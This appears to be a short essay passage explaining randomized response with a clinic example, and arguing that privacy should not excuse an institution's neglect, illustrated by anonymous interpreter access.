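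The clinic can learn about a group without learning about each member. In *randomized response*, each patient tosses a coin in private, says yes if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 60% say yes when asked whether they have avoided the clinic out of fear, about 50 percentage points come from the coin. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of patients have avoided the clinic out of fear, and nobody can tell from a yes who they are. Worst-case training can similarly improve a service for a group without identifying its members.

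An institution could also use privacy as an excuse for neglect. The clinic can't assume that callers hung up on its English-only menu to protect their privacy. It could offer an interpreter to anyone who calls, without asking for a name, and record only the number of calls. It would then learn how many people had been unable to get through, and those who want to stay out of its records could still ask for help.
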